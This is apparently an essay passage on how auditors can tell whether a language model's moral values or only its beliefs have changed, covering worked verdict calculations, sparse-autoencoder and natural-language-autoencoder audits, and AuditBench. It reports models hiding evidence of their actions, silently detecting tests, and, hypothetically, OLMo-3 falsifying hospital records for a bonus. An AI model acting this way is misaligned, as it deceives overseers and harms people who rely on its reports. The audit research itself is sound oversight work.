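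A model's moral verdict can change with context and still be reliable. A model should be more willing to approve of breaking a promise if the prompt adds that keeping it would lead to deaths. Adding a vivid description of screams doesn't justify a change in the same way if the prompt already included the number of people in danger. Sauter and Schirmer could also increase or reduce this sensitivity to context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering, though scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and ethics fell by 1 to 3 points. An auditor still has to find out whether a new context changed the model's beliefs or its values.

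### A changed belief or a changed value

A simple calculation shows how an auditor could do this. Suppose a factory manager wants to skip a safety test so that a medicine reaches patients a week earlier, and a model judges the plan by

verdict = benefit − w × probability of harm

Here w is the weight the model gives to harm. With a benefit of 1, w = 10 and a probability of harm of 0.2, the verdict is 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so the model disapproves. After an update, the model approves. The update may have lowered the model's estimate of the probability of harm, or it may have lowered w.

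| | Probability | w | Verdict | Verdict when the prompt states a probability of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.2 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Changed belief | 0.05 | 10 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Changed value | 0.2 | 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Both changed | 0.05 | 40 | −1 | −7 |

Stating the probability in the prompt restores the old verdict only if the belief had changed. It can also reveal a change that ordinary testing would miss. In the last row, the model assigns harm a much lower probability but a much greater weight. These changes cancel out, so the verdict stays at −1 until the prompt includes the probability.

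A more thorough auditor would state a range of probabilities and find where the verdict switches. It switches when the probability equals the benefit divided by w, which is 0.1 for w = 10 and 0.25 for w = 4. The switching point doesn't depend on what the model believed beforehand, but it does depend on the benefit, so the auditor should state that too.

The test fails if the model doesn't believe the prompt. Suppose the model with the changed belief gives the stated figure only a fifth of the weight and its own estimate the rest. It then uses a probability of 0.08, and its verdict is +0.2, the same as the changed value would produce. Asking the model for its estimate again, or reading the estimate with a well-controlled probe, would help reveal this. A deeper problem is that the badness of harm depends on beliefs about what would follow from it, as in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, so the auditor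 has to state those consequences too.

The same question comes up in real audits. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Mythos 5.1 may be more trusting, or it may care less whether the user has permission. If it refuses once the prompt establishes that the claim is false, misplaced trust is the more likely explanation.

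### Audits that look inside the model

AI labs have begun to measure a model's internals when they audit it before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published safety assessment of the model, lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools the alignment team tried. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card, describes the procedure. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, using a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage after pretraining. It then estimated which features affected the model's behaviour. Their labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same summary reports that Anthropic also monitored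 training with features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where these features were unusually active. Reviewers then examined groups of similar transcripts and found two in which the model had hidden evidence of its actions.

This method's main advantage is that it can flag a transcript that looks harmless. Its weakness as a test of values is that most of the features concern conduct or the model's situation. Even the guilt feature might be active either because the model judges its own action wrong or because it is processing a text about remorse. To tell these apart, an auditor would need matched transcripts in which the model does the same thing with and without permission, and others in which a fictional character feels guilty.

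The number of flagged transcripts also depends on the threshold. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic selected transcripts above the 99th percentile of activation. If the percentile comes from the same batch, the system will flag about 100 of every 10,000 transcripts for each feature, even if the model has done nothing wrong. The number of flags is then a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves, and people have to read the transcripts to find out.

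*Natural language autoencoders*, a newer tool introduced by Anthropic (2026), produce descriptions instead of scores. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, it revealed that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested without saying so. This matters for any audit of values because a model that detects a test may give the verdict its examiners want.

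A description can allow accurate reconstruction of a hidden state and still omit something an auditor needs. If the part of the hidden state that carries the moral verdict makes up 1% of its squared length, a description that leaves out the verdict could still account for the other 99%. The method seems better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to certifying that a model has good values.

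Tools that look inside a model also need to be more useful than careful questioning. In AuditBench, Anthropic gave an AI investigator models with hidden behaviours and compared 13 sets of tools, some of which were internal. The investigator tried each set 16 times on each model. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that generated varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator. The hidden behaviours were deliberately trained in, so the result may not carry over to values that a model acquires by accident.

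### What each view implies for an auditor

The four views recommend different measurements, and each of these can go wrong in its own way.

| If this view is right | Measurement to trust | Likely false alarm | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content has its own place | Moral directions or features that also affect verdicts when ablated | A history of a massacre activates the cruelty feature | The model recognizes cruelty and approves of it |
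| One mechanism evaluates everything | A good-bad direction, tested on morals, manners and prudence | A harsher critic of architecture looks morally changed | The model stops giving extra weight to harm to others |
| Only the decision is separate | Choices under temptation, and the components that link verdicts to them | A model that writes convincing villains looks dangerous | The link fails only in situations the auditor never tried |
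| No unique line exists | Patterns of choice when the prompt fixes the facts | A new belief looks like a new value | A lapse and a bad value produce the same choices |

If a model represents moral content separately, an auditor could monitor it with little compute, since reading a direction takes only one pass through the network. But most of the directions researchers have found show which moral subject a text concerns. The auditor also needs a direction that predicts the model's verdict, and has to check that the model doesn't reach the same verdict without using that direction. When Cho and colleagues reversed a morality direction, most of the model's moral ratings stayed the same.

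If moral judgments share a mechanism with other judgments of good and bad, some changes would be easier to detect. Damage to a model's general standard of good and bad might show up in questions about etiquette or careless reasoning, which the model would be less likely to answer deceptively. The auditor should then compare how much each kind of judgment has changed. If disapproval of cruelty, rudeness and bad arguments falls together, that suggests the general standard has changed. A fall for cruelty alone suggests a narrower change, which an average would hide.

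If only the decision is separate, high scores on ETHICS give almost no reassurance. An auditor should measure the gap between a model's verdicts and its conduct, as Reblitz-Richardson did with OLMo-3 in the hospital scenario. Natural language autoencoders would help if they could show whether the model represented the situation as real.

If no unique line separates moral judgment from world knowledge, no measurement can identify a model's values without assumptions about what counts as a mistake. An auditor can still state those assumptions and check whether the conclusion depends on them. Suppose OLMo-3 enters a false waiting time in a hospital's records when a bonus is at stake, but enters the true time once the bonus is removed. The incentive then explains the false entry. The hospital has the same reason not to let the model fill in its records whether the auditor calls this weakness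 of will or a preference for money.
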